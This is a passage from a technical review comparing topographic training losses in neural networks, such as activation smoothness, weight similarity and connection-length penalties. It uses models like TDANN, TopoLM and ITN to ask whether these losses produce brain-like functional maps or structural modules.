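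Images are two-dimensional, and TDANN's starting positions preserved some of that layout. Text has no comparable layout, so language is a harder test of whether smoothness is a general principle. Rathi and colleagues based TopoLM on the design of GPT-2, a small transformer that predicts the next word or word fragment. They placed the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward layer on a 28 × 28 grid and trained the model on 10 billion words and word fragments of web text.

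Rathi and colleagues halve the relative loss, so it runs from 0 to 1. A layer of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, and comparing them all at every step would take too much computation. For each batch, they instead picked five random neighbourhoods per layer. Each was at most 11 units wide and 11 high, so it contained no more than 7,260 pairs. This also means the loss encourages units to respond alike only over short distances, so the same preference can appear in several separate patches.

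They then showed TopoLM nouns and verbs and mapped which units responded more strongly to each. They measured clustering with Moran's I, a score of how closely neighbouring points on a map agree. It is near 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for a perfectly clustered one. The score was 0.48 for TopoLM, 0.11 for an otherwise identical model with no spatial loss, and 0.96 for the corresponding map from human brain scans.

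Brain scanners average over many neurons, so Rathi and colleagues also blurred the models' activations to imitate a scan. Blurring raised TopoLM's score to 0.81, much closer to the human figure, but also raised the control's to 0.60. Much of the clustering in the blurred maps therefore comes from the blurring, so the unblurred scores are a fairer test of the loss.

An earlier brain-imaging study found separate responses to nouns and verbs when the words were concrete but not when they were abstract. TopoLM reproduced this difference, with a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the control scored 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. Nothing in the loss distinguishes concrete from abstract words, so this result is harder to dismiss as something the researchers built in. Unlike in the brain, TopoLM's language-selective units did not respond more strongly to sentences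 than to unconnected words, and neither did the control's.

TopoLM, the smoother model, predicted text slightly less well than the control. Its validation loss, measured on text outside the training set, was 3.075 against 2.966. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next fragment of text, so TopoLM typically gave that fragment about 10% less probability. It also scored lower on BLiMP, a test of telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, with 0.71 against 0.76. It scored higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that required further training, with 0.68 against 0.65. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss may have reduced overfitting on GLUE, but with only one model of each kind, the three-point difference could also be chance. Their phrase "virtually no cost" fits the GLUE result better than the result for next-word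 prediction.

### One sheet for sight, sound and language

TDANN and TopoLM give every layer its own sheet, so a map cannot continue from one layer to the next. Topo-Omni, the model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, puts its visual, auditory and language layers on one continuous sheet. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model with about three billion parameters that accepts video, sound and text, and trained it further on 4,364 videos. The model learned to reproduce captions that the original had written, while the relative loss, weighted by one half and computed on 100 random neighbourhoods at a time, organized the sheet.

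The control received the same further training without the spatial loss. Both models contained similar numbers of units selective for faces, scenes, voices and other categories, and the selectivity was about equally strong. Topo-Omni gathered these units into large patches, while the control scattered them. Moran's I within the selective regions was higher in Topo-Omni for all ten categories and functions tested, though the gap was much smaller for language, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and demanding mental work. The developers tested those three with written text but had trained the sheet on video and sound.

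Topo-Omni scored 43.78% on OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, and the control scored 43.70%. The two models also predicted human brain activity almost equally well. The paper concludes that spatial organization did not measurably reduce performance. This is true of Topo-Omni, but its design may explain why. After each layer, a trainable matrix projects the activations onto the sheet, and a second matrix reverses the projection before the activations continue through the network. Training could therefore smooth the sheet by changing these projections while barely changing the underlying computation. TDANN and TopoLM, which learned their task and layout together from the start, both lost some performance.

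### Smoothing weights instead of responses

Some networks described as topographic use a weight-similarity loss, which encourages neighbouring units to have similar incoming weights. It is easy to confuse with an activation-smoothness loss because both can produce smooth maps, but a researcher could compute it from the weights alone, without measuring the units' responses to images.

Similar weights do not guarantee similar responses. Suppose one unit has weights of 1 and 0.1 on two independent inputs, and its neighbour has weights of 1 and −0.1. Their weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if the second input's standard deviation is 100 times the first's, the units' weighted sums have a correlation of −0.98. Conversely, two units with entirely different weights can respond identically if each receives a different input and the two inputs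 always rise and fall together.

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) used a weight-similarity loss in their All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN). Unlike a convolutional network, the All-TNN lets every unit learn its own weights for its own patch of the image. The loss is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between each unit's incoming weights and those of the next unit along the row and the next one down the column, averaged over the layer. Neighbours with similar weights detect similar features, but if they receive different patches, they may respond differently to the same photograph.

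All-TNN developed a smooth map of edge angles in its first layer and clusters selective for faces, places and tools in its last. Two networks with the same design but no spatial loss developed neither, so training on natural images alone was not enough to produce them. In the published version of the study, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) also report that All-TNN uses little energy, which they take as a sign that smooth organization has a metabolic benefit.

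*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) introduces TopoLoss, another way to smooth incoming weights. TopoLoss arranges a layer's weights on a sheet, with one unit's incoming weights at each position. It then blurs a copy of the sheet by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. The loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the original and the blurred copy. Sharp differences between neighbours lower the similarity because blurring removes them, while gradual changes remain. In a convolutional layer, each position holds a filter that the network applies across the image, so TopoLoss arranges filters rather than individual units.

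Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to convolutional networks and transformers, for images and text. They report a 3% drop in accuracy for a ResNet-18 with TopoLoss and a 6% drop for TDANN, each relative to the same network without a spatial loss. This is only weak evidence in favour of TopoLoss, because their network learned from labelled images and TDANN from unlabelled ones. At the strongest TopoLoss setting they tried, accuracy fell by 25%.

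The name TopoLoss now covers more than one formula. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and D'souza, 2026) uses it for the sum of squared differences between the weights of adjacent units. Truong and Hasson's weight-similarity loss uses the straight-line distance between those weights.

| | What the loss compares | Effect of halving every weight in the layer |
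|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | direction of neighbours' incoming weights | none |
| Deb and colleagues | a sheet of incoming weights and its blurred copy, by cosine similarity | none |
| Truong and Hasson | straight-line distance between neighbours' incoming weights | halves the loss |
| Ranka and colleagues | squared distance between neighbours' incoming weights | divides the loss by four |

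A network can therefore lower the last two losses by shrinking its weights, without making any two units detect more similar things. The cosine versions prevent this. None of the four losses depends on a connection's length or on where a unit sends its output, so two neighbours can fully minimize any of them while both take their input from the far side of the previous layer.

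## Which loss produces structural modules

Structural modules require weak connections between groups of units. A connection-length penalty can weaken these connections directly because it acts on the weights, whereas an activation-smoothness loss can change them only through the responses of units in the same layer. This gives length penalties an advantage, but short connections don't guarantee modules, and some of the best-known evidence for length penalties is about the positions of units rather than their connections.

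### Grouping on the sheet in *Growing Brains*

The twenty tasks in *Growing Brains* imitate laboratory experiments on rodents and monkeys. Many share steps, so an efficient network would devote one group of units to each step and reuse it across tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a network on these tasks with BIMT, applying the distance term only to connections between hidden units.

To find functional groups, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied in each task and clustered units with similar profiles. Only about 100 of the 400 hidden units varied enough to matter. They assessed how compact the groups were on the 20 × 20 sheet by the share of isolated units, which had none of their own group among their eight neighbours, and by the average size of a group in space.

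On both measures, the length-penalized network was far more orderly than 10,000 random shuffles of its important units, while networks with L1 alone or no penalty were not. The pattern was the same when the units lay on a line and for a harder set of 84 tasks.

The L1 network could look disorderly on both measures even if it consisted of perfectly separate modules. The L1 penalty ignores position, so the units' positions are in effect randomly shuffled, and the units of each module would be scattered over the sheet, like the A and B units in ABAB.

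Neither measure includes a weight. They show that the length penalty and the swaps together brought units with similar functions close to one another, which is a property of a functional map, but not that few connections ran between the groups. In the length-penalized network, connection strength fell quickly with distance but had a second peak of fairly strong connections at about 0.6 of the sheet's width. Liu and colleagues think these probably linked different modules. If so, the groups were compact but still exchanged a good deal of information.

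### Short connections without boundaries

The main objection to length penalties is that short wiring need not be modular. Suppose each unit on a 20 × 20 grid connects only to the units directly above, below, left and right of it. Every connection is as short as the grid allows, but the pattern is the same everywhere, so there are no boundaries between modules. A length penalty could push a network toward this lattice instead of modules.

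The standard modularity score, Q, does not distinguish the grid from a network with real modules. Cutting the grid into 16 blocks of 5 × 5 units leaves 640 of its 760 connections (84%) inside a block. Random wiring among the same units would keep about 6% inside, so Q is 0.78. Moving every cut over by one unit makes the blocks unequal, but Q is still 0.78. In the four-unit network, by contrast, moving one B unit into the A group lowers Q from 0.50 to 0.22. A real module has a boundary in a particular place, so one way to check for it is to move the boundary and see how far Q falls.

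A high Q in a spatial network may therefore partly reflect short connections. Mészáros and colleagues trained spiking networks with no penalty on the weights, and so no training pressure to form separate groups, then deleted the longest 5% to 30% of the connections. Deleting them clearly raised Q in the networks whose units had positions. In those whose units had no positions, Q rose only about as much as it would in a random network.

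A boundary between modules can form only if connections across it are less useful, or more heavily penalized, than connections elsewhere. Separable tasks make these connections less useful. If one set of units computes p from u and another computes q from v, neither computation depends on the other, and a length penalty can remove any connections between the two sets. If both outputs depend on the same intermediate results, cutting those connections increases the task loss.

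A gap in the layout meets the second condition, because every connection across it is long. Jacobs and Jordan created such a gap by separating the "what" and "where" outputs, and Bullinaria and Bowers needed a gap to get modules. An evenly spaced grid with evenly spread inputs and outputs has no gap, so the boundary between modules would have to come from the task.

Sharp boundaries can also arise from gradual differences. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a model of grid cells by Fiete, who also worked on *Growing Brains* with Khona. Grid cells map an animal's surroundings and come in distinct groups, each using a different spatial scale. In the model, the cells' properties vary smoothly along one dimension of the brain, and the cells interact locally. They sort themselves into groups with clear boundaries, where the scale of the map changes abruptly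 but the properties of individual cells do not. These are therefore boundaries in function, and they need both the smooth gradient and the local interactions.

### The kind of modularity that spatial penalties produce

Béna and Goodman note that researchers who minimized connection costs to obtain modules had to add another technique. BIMT adds unit swapping, and another group of studies adds communicability, a measure of how easily signals can pass between two units. It sums all the direct and indirect routes between them, giving longer routes less weight.

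In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) spaced 100 recurrent units evenly in a three-dimensional box. Their main penalty multiplied each weight by the length of the connection and by the communicability between the two units. For each type of penalty, they trained 1,000 ordinary networks to remember a goal and choose the option closer to it, and 100 spiking networks to recognize spoken digits. They varied the penalty's strength from network to network.

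Modularity rose during training with both L1 and the spatial penalty, but rose further with the spatial penalty. Sheeran and colleagues also measured how evenly the weights were distributed, using entropy, which is low when a few connections hold most of the total weight. Four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one holds 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Among the spatial networks, those with higher modularity had lower entropy, while modular L1 networks still had high entropy.

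They interpret this to mean that L1 allows many modular layouts, while the spatial penalty restricts the network to a narrower set in which short connections are the strong ones. In a representative network, the correlation between weight and distance was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, when distance accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the weights. The lattice objection applies here too, because a lattice has all its weight on a small number of short connections and so also combines a high Q with low entropy. These two measures together therefore can't establish that the networks had boundaries.

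Low entropy and modularity can also occur separately. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks*, compared eleven kinds of network on three decision tasks. Some had units at the positions of real neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and others had units on an artificial grid. Some began training with weights based on the recorded activity of those neurons. Only some of the penalties included communicability.

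Modularity (Q) reached about 0.4 to 0.5 in three of the eleven kinds of network, all of which combined real positions with a penalty that multiplied weight, distance and communicability. In weakly constrained networks, Q was about 0.1. One of the three most modular kinds had high entropy, while four other kinds had lower entropy but were much less modular. The penalty in those four matched the overall distribution of communicability to the mouse's instead of multiplying each weight by it. Shakiba and colleagues conclude that sparse, structured connections and modularity are "related but not identical outcomes".

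Because the most modular networks in both studies had communicability in their penalties, their modularity can't be attributed to distance alone. Mészáros and colleagues isolate distance better by comparing a length penalty with plain L1, and they found that modularity kept rising only under the length penalty. They divided the distances by their average so that the two penalties had similar overall strength. At the highest strength, though, deleting all the recurrent connections in the plain L1 networks did not reduce accuracy, so the comparison there is between a recurrent network and networks that no longer relied on recurrence. The units in this experiment could also move, which let them form gaps that a fixed grid doesn't have.

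### How much separation specialization needs

Even a clean boundary in the wiring doesn't guarantee that the units on either side do different jobs. Béna and Goodman posted a first version of their test of this in 2021 and published the final version in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their two modules of 25 units had every possible internal connection and a share p of the possible connections between them. This gives a simple formula for the modularity score:

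Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Each module could send up to 25 × 25 = 625 connections to the other. The table shows how many remain at different values of Q.

| Share of cross-connections present | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 0 |
| 50% | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 10% | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 1% | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.498 |

These numbers help explain why specialization was weak at a Q of 0.4 and rose sharply only near the ceiling of 0.5. The modules needed to exchange only whether their digits were odd or even, but 62 connections can carry much more than that, including enough information to identify the other module's digit. Q measures the share of connections that cross the boundary rather than their number, which limits how much information can cross.

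Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate small network to read each digit from a module's activity, they silenced one module and measured the effect on reading each digit, and they compared a module's activity across trials in which one digit stayed the same and the other changed. All three measures followed a similar curve, so the late rise in specialization is unlikely to be an artifact of any one measure.

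Specialization also depended on the task and the available resources. The modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, since recognizing one digit revealed much about the other. They specialized more when they received letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set. When each module received only its own image, specialization depended mainly on the number of cross-connections. When both modules received both images, it depended mainly on the size of the modules, which specialized when neither had enough units to recognize both digits by itself.

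Specialization also changed over time. With many cross-connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, and it kept falling if the images were noisy, because each time step then brought new information. A module can therefore be specialized early in a computation and less specialized later.

A length penalty can meet one of these conditions, because it makes connections between distant groups scarce. To do so in a network like Béna and Goodman's, it would have to leave only a handful of those connections. The Q of 0.4 to 0.5 in the mouse-based networks isn't directly comparable, since the maximum Q depends on the number of groups, but it doesn't guarantee that the modules had different functions. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, but their task was almost ideally suited to a division of labour.

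### Smoothness and virtual fibres

The case that smoothness losses produce structural modules depends on the claim that smooth maps lead to short wiring. The main evidence comes from TDANN. Its layers have no connections between units on the same sheet, so any saving must come from the connections between one sheet and the next. Margalit and colleagues estimated the length of these connections by drawing what they call virtual fibres.

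They showed the network a photograph and picked out the most active units in two adjacent layers, the top 5% in early layers and the top 1% in later ones. On the first layer's sheet, they added starting points for fibres until the average distance from an active unit to the nearest starting point was within 0.9 mm in early layers or 10 mm in later ones. They then placed the same number of endpoints among the active units on the second layer's sheet, matched starting points to endpoints, and added up the distances. The sheets have no natural position relative to each other, so they laid them edge to edge in four ways and averaged the results.

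As the strength α of the smoothness loss rose, the active units in later layers gathered into clusters and the fibres became shorter, but accuracy at naming objects fell. Margalit and colleagues conclude that low to intermediate strengths gave the best balance. At α = 0.25, the fibres in TDANN were shorter than those in either the network trained on object labels or the one trained with the absolute loss.

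Margalit and colleagues had to take this indirect approach because convolutional weights are shared, but they also suggest that in the brain, a rule acting only within one area might shorten the fibres between areas. Development would then not need a mechanism for measuring those fibres.

Other researchers have since treated the link between smoothness and wiring length as established. Topo-Omni's developers call smoothness a proxy for wiring cost, and *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* describes the organization that such models capture as "a by-product of minimizing wiring-length". In TDANN's training, however, the loss increased smoothness, and the shorter fibres were the by-product.

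The estimate also favours smooth networks by construction, because clustering the active units reduces the number of fibres regardless of how the sheets are connected. On a later-layer sheet, which is 70 mm wide, one fibre is enough if the active units form a single tight cluster, but if they are spread evenly, it takes roughly eight to bring them within an average of 10 mm of a fibre.

More importantly, the estimate depends only on the units' positions and activations, not on the network's weights. Two networks with the same positions and activations would have the same estimated fibre length even if one had ten times as many connections. Shared weights make connection length hard to penalize during training, but researchers can still measure it afterwards because each use of a shared weight joins two units at known positions.

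### The same responses with three times the wire

The four-unit network shows that hidden units can respond the same way under very different wiring. In the order AABB, the A units at first connect only to p and the B units only to q. We can then connect every hidden unit to both outputs, giving the two new connections from the A units to q weights of 1 and −1, and doing the same for those from the B units to p. The added signals cancel, so the outputs are still p = 2u and q = 2v. The hidden units receive the same inputs as before, so their responses and correlations don't change either.

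The four new connections are 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 steps long. They add 8 steps of wire to the original 4, for a total of 12, and a third of all connections now run between the two groups. The table also includes a version without the extra connections, in which p and q have swapped positions.

| | AABB | AABB with every hidden unit connected to both outputs | AABB with p and q exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
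| Outputs | p = 2u, q = 2v | p = 2u, q = 2v | p = 2u, q = 2v |
| Mean correlation of adjacent hidden units | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Q, with the A path and the B path as groups | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Total wire | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The task loss and the smoothness loss on the hidden layer are the same for all three networks, so neither drives training to remove the cross-connections, which lower Q from 1/2 to 1/6. A length penalty or plain L1 would remove them, because they add to either penalty without improving the outputs. Exchanging p and q keeps the modules separate and L1 unchanged, but increases the wire from 4 to 10. Only a term that includes distances between layers can favour the shorter version. TDANN reduces this second problem by giving units positions that match the part of the image they respond to, which roughly aligns one sheet with the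 next.

In TDANN, the next layer also has a smoothness loss, which indirectly constrains the weights leading into that layer because its responses depend on them. For example, if all the added weights in the four-unit network were 1, both outputs would equal 2u + 2v. Their correlation would rise from 0 to 1, which would change a smoothness loss on the output layer. The loss would not change if the added signals cancelled. Exact cancellation is artificial, but in a large layer many weak connections can approximately cancel.

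Margalit and colleagues have some evidence that the reply holds in practice. They artificially raised the activity of units in one part of a late TDANN layer and measured the effect on the next layer through the trained weights. Stimulating a face patch produced localized activity in a face patch in the next layer, much as it does in macaques. Unlike the virtual fibres, this test uses the network's real connections, and it suggests that the strongest of them join patches with the same preference. But they counted only the most active 5% of units in the next layer as responding, so the face patch could have many weaker connections to other patches without affecting the result. A structural module requires those connections to be weak in total as well as individually.

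## Which loss produces functional maps

A connection-length penalty does not depend on what units respond to, so it can produce a functional map only indirectly, by bringing together units that share inputs. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, tested this on photographs with their Interactive Topographic Network (ITN). The model developed only weak maps with the length penalty alone, but strong maps when the connections from one layer to the next also had to have positive weights.

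### A length penalty for recognizing faces, objects and scenes

ITN starts with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that had already learned to recognize faces, objects and scenes. The ResNet-50's outputs pass to three more layers that represent successive parts of the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area in primates. Each of these three layers arranges its units on a 32 × 32 grid. In the main version, every grid position holds an excitatory unit, whose outgoing weights are all positive, and an inhibitory unit, whose outgoing weights are all negative. Only the excitatory units connect to the next layer. The network learned to name 100 faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene from 150,000 images.

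The three spatial layers are not convolutional, so a length penalty can act on their weights directly. Blauch and colleagues used Jacobs and Jordan's penalty with the distance squared:

λ Σ dᵢⱼ² · wᵢⱼ² / (1 + wᵢⱼ²)

Doubling a connection's length therefore quadruples its penalty. The sum includes lateral connections, which join units in the same layer, and feedforward connections, which run from one layer to the next. For a feedforward connection, d is the distance between the two units' grid positions, so a connection between matching positions has no penalty.

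To score the maps, they compared the response correlation r of each pair of units with the distance between them:

T = (1/m) Σ z(rᵢⱼ) / dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all m pairs in a layer. The function z subtracts the average correlation and divides by the standard deviation, so T does not rise just because every pair correlates highly. T is high when the pairs with above-average correlations are close together. In the four-unit network, T is 0.20 for AABB and −0.16 for ABAB. A second version of the score replaces r with a measure of how similar two units' preferences for faces, objects and scenes are, so this version is high when units with the same preference form patches.

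Blauch and colleagues then varied whether feedforward weights had to be positive, whether excitatory and inhibitory units were separate, and whether the layers had lateral connections. One of the eight combinations is redundant, leaving seven designs. They trained each design at a range of penalty strengths, picked the strength with the highest T, and trained a new network at that strength. This gave every design its best chance of forming a map, so a failure to form one is more convincing evidence against the design than it would be at a single fixed strength.

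| Constraint on the signs of weights | Lateral connections | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | with or without | weak |
| Separate excitatory and inhibitory units | with or without | somewhat stronger, especially without |
| Positive feedforward weights | with or without | strong |
| Both constraints (the main version) | with | strong |

Blauch and colleagues conclude that a pressure for local wiring was, on its own, "insufficient to drive substantial topographic organization". Maps formed without lateral connections, although networks that lacked them were more than four percentage points less accurate. Layer normalization mattered more. Without it, most designs were too unstable to train, and those that did train had weaker maps. The researchers think it helps by making units compete, since it rescales each unit's activity relative to the rest of the layer.

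The main version developed patches for faces, objects and scenes in all three layers. The patches in one layer lay roughly above those in the layer before, as would be encouraged by connections between matching positions, which carry no penalty. Correlations between units fell smoothly with distance, much as they do in macaques, even when the network was shown only objects. The penalty has no term for any of these patterns. Increasing λ tenfold reduced the wiring cost about seventeenfold and barely changed accuracy.

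At equal λ, the designs with clear patches also had the lowest wiring penalties. This makes the failure of the unconstrained designs more puzzling, because a network allowed weights of either sign could have used only positive ones and reached the same orderly, lower-penalty solution. Negative weights may have improved accuracy slightly, but enough to outweigh the extra wiring penalty. Or training may have missed the orderly solution because gradient descent changes weights gradually and can't easily move a unit's whole function to another part of the grid. The compact groups in *Growing Brains* fit the second explanation, since BIMT allows negative weights but also swaps units directly. However, the tasks and penalties were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

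### Why the sign of a weight matters

Suppose two units each output a weighted sum of the same inputs, and those inputs are independent and have equal variance. If the units' weights are w₁, w₂, … and v₁, v₂, …, the covariance of their outputs is proportional to Σ wₖvₖ, and the standard deviation of each output is proportional to the length of its weight vector. The correlation between the units is therefore

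r = Σ wₖvₖ / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

Here the correlation r between two units is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have r = 0, because the products 1 and −1 cancel. A length penalty depends on the size of a weight but not its sign, so this pair incurs the same penalty as two neighbours that both have weights (1, 1). The task loss will often be lower for the uncorrelated pair, because it carries both the sum and the difference of the inputs, while the identical pair carries only the sum. A network can thus have very short connections between layers even though its neighbouring units have uncorrelated responses.

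If no weight can be negative, the product of two units' weights on the same input can't be negative, so the units' correlation is at least zero. It equals zero only if they share no inputs. Short connections make neighbours share inputs. On a line where each unit takes the three nearest inputs with weights of 1, adjacent units share two inputs and correlate at 2/3, units two steps apart correlate at 1/3, and units three steps apart correlate at 0. This is a smooth map. If weights can be negative, short connections don't guarantee one. Adjacent units with weights (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) use the same length of wire but have a correlation of zero.

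Training on the task also discourages too much correlation, because a layer of similar units can't represent much. When all weights are positive and connections are short, neighbouring units are bound to be somewhat correlated, but distant units don't have to be. Blauch and colleagues say this is why correlation declines with distance in ITN.

The derivation simplifies the real network, whose inputs are correlated and whose units set negative sums to zero. Layer normalization and lateral inhibition can also make two units' responses change in opposite directions. The derivation therefore explains why positive weights push neighbours toward similar responses, but it does not predict how strong the correlations will be.

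The ITN results also limit where the wiring theory of cortical maps applies. Connections between cortical areas come mainly from excitatory neurons, so short wiring may well produce smooth maps in the brain. Ordinary artificial networks freely mix positive and negative weights, so these results give little reason to expect that a length penalty alone would produce a map in them.

### What determines where the patches go

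Changing the random starting weights moved ITN's patches to different parts of the grid. In people, face-selective and place-selective areas occur in consistent locations, with the place-selective areas closer to the brain's midline. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, suggest that connections from earlier visual areas account for this consistency. Those earlier areas are retinotopic, meaning they preserve the layout of the image on the retina, with the centre of gaze at one end and the edges of vision at the other. People usually look straight at faces, while scenes fill the whole visual field.

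To test the idea, they used a version of ITN with positive feedforward weights and two spatial layers. They converted each image to polar coordinates, so that one axis ran from the centre of gaze to the edge, and showed scenes at about twice the average size of faces and objects. They also added a second length penalty, on the connections carrying visual input into the first spatial layer.

In all eight trained networks, the patches for faces lay on the side nearest the centre of gaze and those for scenes on the side nearest the edge of vision. Brain scans showed the same relationship in people, whose place-selective areas lay closer to the parts of an earlier visual area that respond to the edge of vision. The patches in the model mostly stayed in place when the images grew or shrank, so their positions did not simply reflect which part of the visual field an image covered. In networks trained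 with less variety in image size, the patches for scenes and objects were less stable.

Without the second penalty, the networks still formed strong patches, but in different places each time. Blauch and colleagues had raised the penalty within the spatial layers fivefold to compensate, so a weaker overall wiring penalty probably doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that local wiring penalties encourage smoothness while long-range penalties determine the global layout. The conclusion about smoothness depends on the positive weights, which every network in the study had.

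Results are also mixed for visuotopic maps, a simpler kind in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. In *Wiring Minimization of Deep Neural Networks Reveal Conditions in which Multiple Visuotopic Areas Emerge*, Obeid tested whether minimizing total wire length in a deep network would reproduce the brain's series of these maps. Purely feedforward networks typically produced one map and sometimes none. Several maps appeared only with enough lateral connections. ITN formed its category patches without lateral connections, so the connections that one kind of map needs may not matter for another.

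### TDANN against ITN

In the study that introduced TDANN, Margalit and colleagues compared both approaches against the same human data. The data were brain scans of eight people who had viewed faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. The researchers showed 1,440 images from these categories to TDANN and to a version of ITN.

| | People | TDANN | ITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human category responses | 0.72 to 0.75 (between people) | 0.69 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.56 |
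| Smoothness of category maps | | no significant difference from people | no significant difference from people |
| Number of patches | | no significant difference from people | more than twice as many |
| Average patch size | | no significant difference from people | no significant difference from people |
| Overlap of face and body selectivity | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Overlap of face and place selectivity | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.36 |

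The first row measures which categories evoke similar patterns of selectivity, regardless of where the units are. For the two overlap scores, 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means that units selective for one category are always selective for the other. TDANN's scores are closer to people's on most rows, but ITN's are closer on the separation of faces from places, which TDANN exaggerates. The two models' maps are about equally smooth, so a length penalty with positive weights can make maps about as smooth as a loss that directly encourages smoothness.

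The gap in the first row is weak evidence about the spatial losses, because TDANN's own control, which has no spatial loss, scored almost as high as TDANN. Most of TDANN's lead must therefore come from something other than its smoothness loss, and TDANN and the other model differ in several other ways.

The comparison of patch counts may depend on the task. TDANN lost its patches when it learned from labels at the same α, whereas ITN learned from labels and formed many. If both had learned from labels, the comparison might have favoured ITN. *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning* (Sander and Hasson, 2026) also found that networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for naming categories, can be about as accurate as networks trained with a contrastive loss, the kind TDANN uses, and still have different maps.

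The models also differ in architecture. TDANN applies its spatial loss throughout the network, while ITN adds a few square grids to a network without a spatial loss. This version of ITN was also trained only on ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs, and not on the separate sets of faces and scenes that Blauch and colleagues used for their main model.

TDANN also had an advantage over ITN because only its units were arranged by their responses before the main training. Margalit and colleagues showed a trained network striped patterns and tried millions of position swaps within small neighbourhoods of each sheet, keeping those that brought units with correlated responses closer together. They then fixed the positions and reset the weights. They arranged the units first because convolutional units share weights, so a change that suits one part of the sheet also changes distant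 parts, and a smooth map may be impossible from arbitrary positions. They also chose α partly for its match to human patch counts and category responses, two of the measures in the comparison, while Blauch and colleagues had tuned ITN only for orderly maps in general.

### Does a correlation loss explain the map or impose it?

Even if TDANN won a fair comparison, that would not show that its loss explains why the brain has maps. Blauch and colleagues, who knew an earlier version of TDANN, object that it imposes a map based on measured responses instead of deriving one from constraints on connections. Recordings from macaques show that the correlation between neurons falls with distance, and TDANN's loss trains its units to show the same decline. The trained network can therefore reveal the consequences of the decline but not its cause. In ITN, the decline appeared even though the loss never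 compares the responses of two units.

The objection is weaker for pinwheels and patch counts, which the loss doesn't specify. It also applies to ITN to some extent. By the cosine argument, positive weights and short connections together push neighbours toward positive correlation, so the design partly builds in the map. Blauch and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their constraints encourage correlation between neighbours "without specifying how correlated they should be". They also selected the penalty strength that gave the strongest map. ITN's explanation has the advantage of evidence apart from the maps, since anatomists can observe short wiring and excitatory projections directly.

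Margalit and colleagues suggest that the brain itself may rely on a local rule for smoothness, which would count against the objection. ITN offers some support for using smoothness as a proxy for short wiring, because its wiring cost produces correlations that fall with distance. But it did so reliably only when feedforward weights were positive. TDANN's weights can have either sign, so the best evidence that short wiring leads to smoothness comes from a different kind of network.

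### Similar responses or similar weights

A controlled comparison would use the same network and task and change only the spatial loss. Truong and Hasson did this in *Beyond topography*, published in July 2026, but their two losses were activation smoothness and weight similarity. They applied each loss only to the last layer before the outputs and compared the resulting networks with an otherwise identical one that had no spatial loss.

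The small networks classified handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The researchers also fine-tuned a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on 100 categories of photograph, with 256 units arranged in a 16 × 16 grid. For it, they tried two strengths of each loss and trained five networks per setting. Every unit in the spatial layer received the same inputs, so neighbours with similar weights also had to respond fairly similarly.

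In the small networks, strongly correlated units were closer together with weight similarity than with activation smoothness. The difference was sharper in the larger network, where almost every pair trained with activation smoothness had a correlation above 0.96, the highest threshold Truong and Hasson used. Strongly correlated units were therefore about as far apart on average as units chosen at random, roughly 8.3 grid steps. With weight similarity, fewer pairs passed the higher thresholds, and those that did were closer together.

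| ResNet-34 | No spatial loss | Activation smoothness, λ = 0.3 | Activation smoothness, λ = 1 | Weight similarity, λ = 0.3 | Weight similarity, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Moran's I | near 0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Effective dimensionality | 52.9 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 38.1 | 21.2 |
| Effective dimensionality after rescaling each image | 51.6 | 49.2 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 21.2 |

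Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which the layer's activity varies. It was near 1 because the 256 units had learned to share a large signal that made the whole layer more active for some images than for others. The units also carried smaller individual signals, without which the network could hardly have sorted photographs into 100 categories with 89% accuracy. When Truong and Hasson rescaled the activations for each image to the same overall size, effective dimensionality returned to nearly that of the control.

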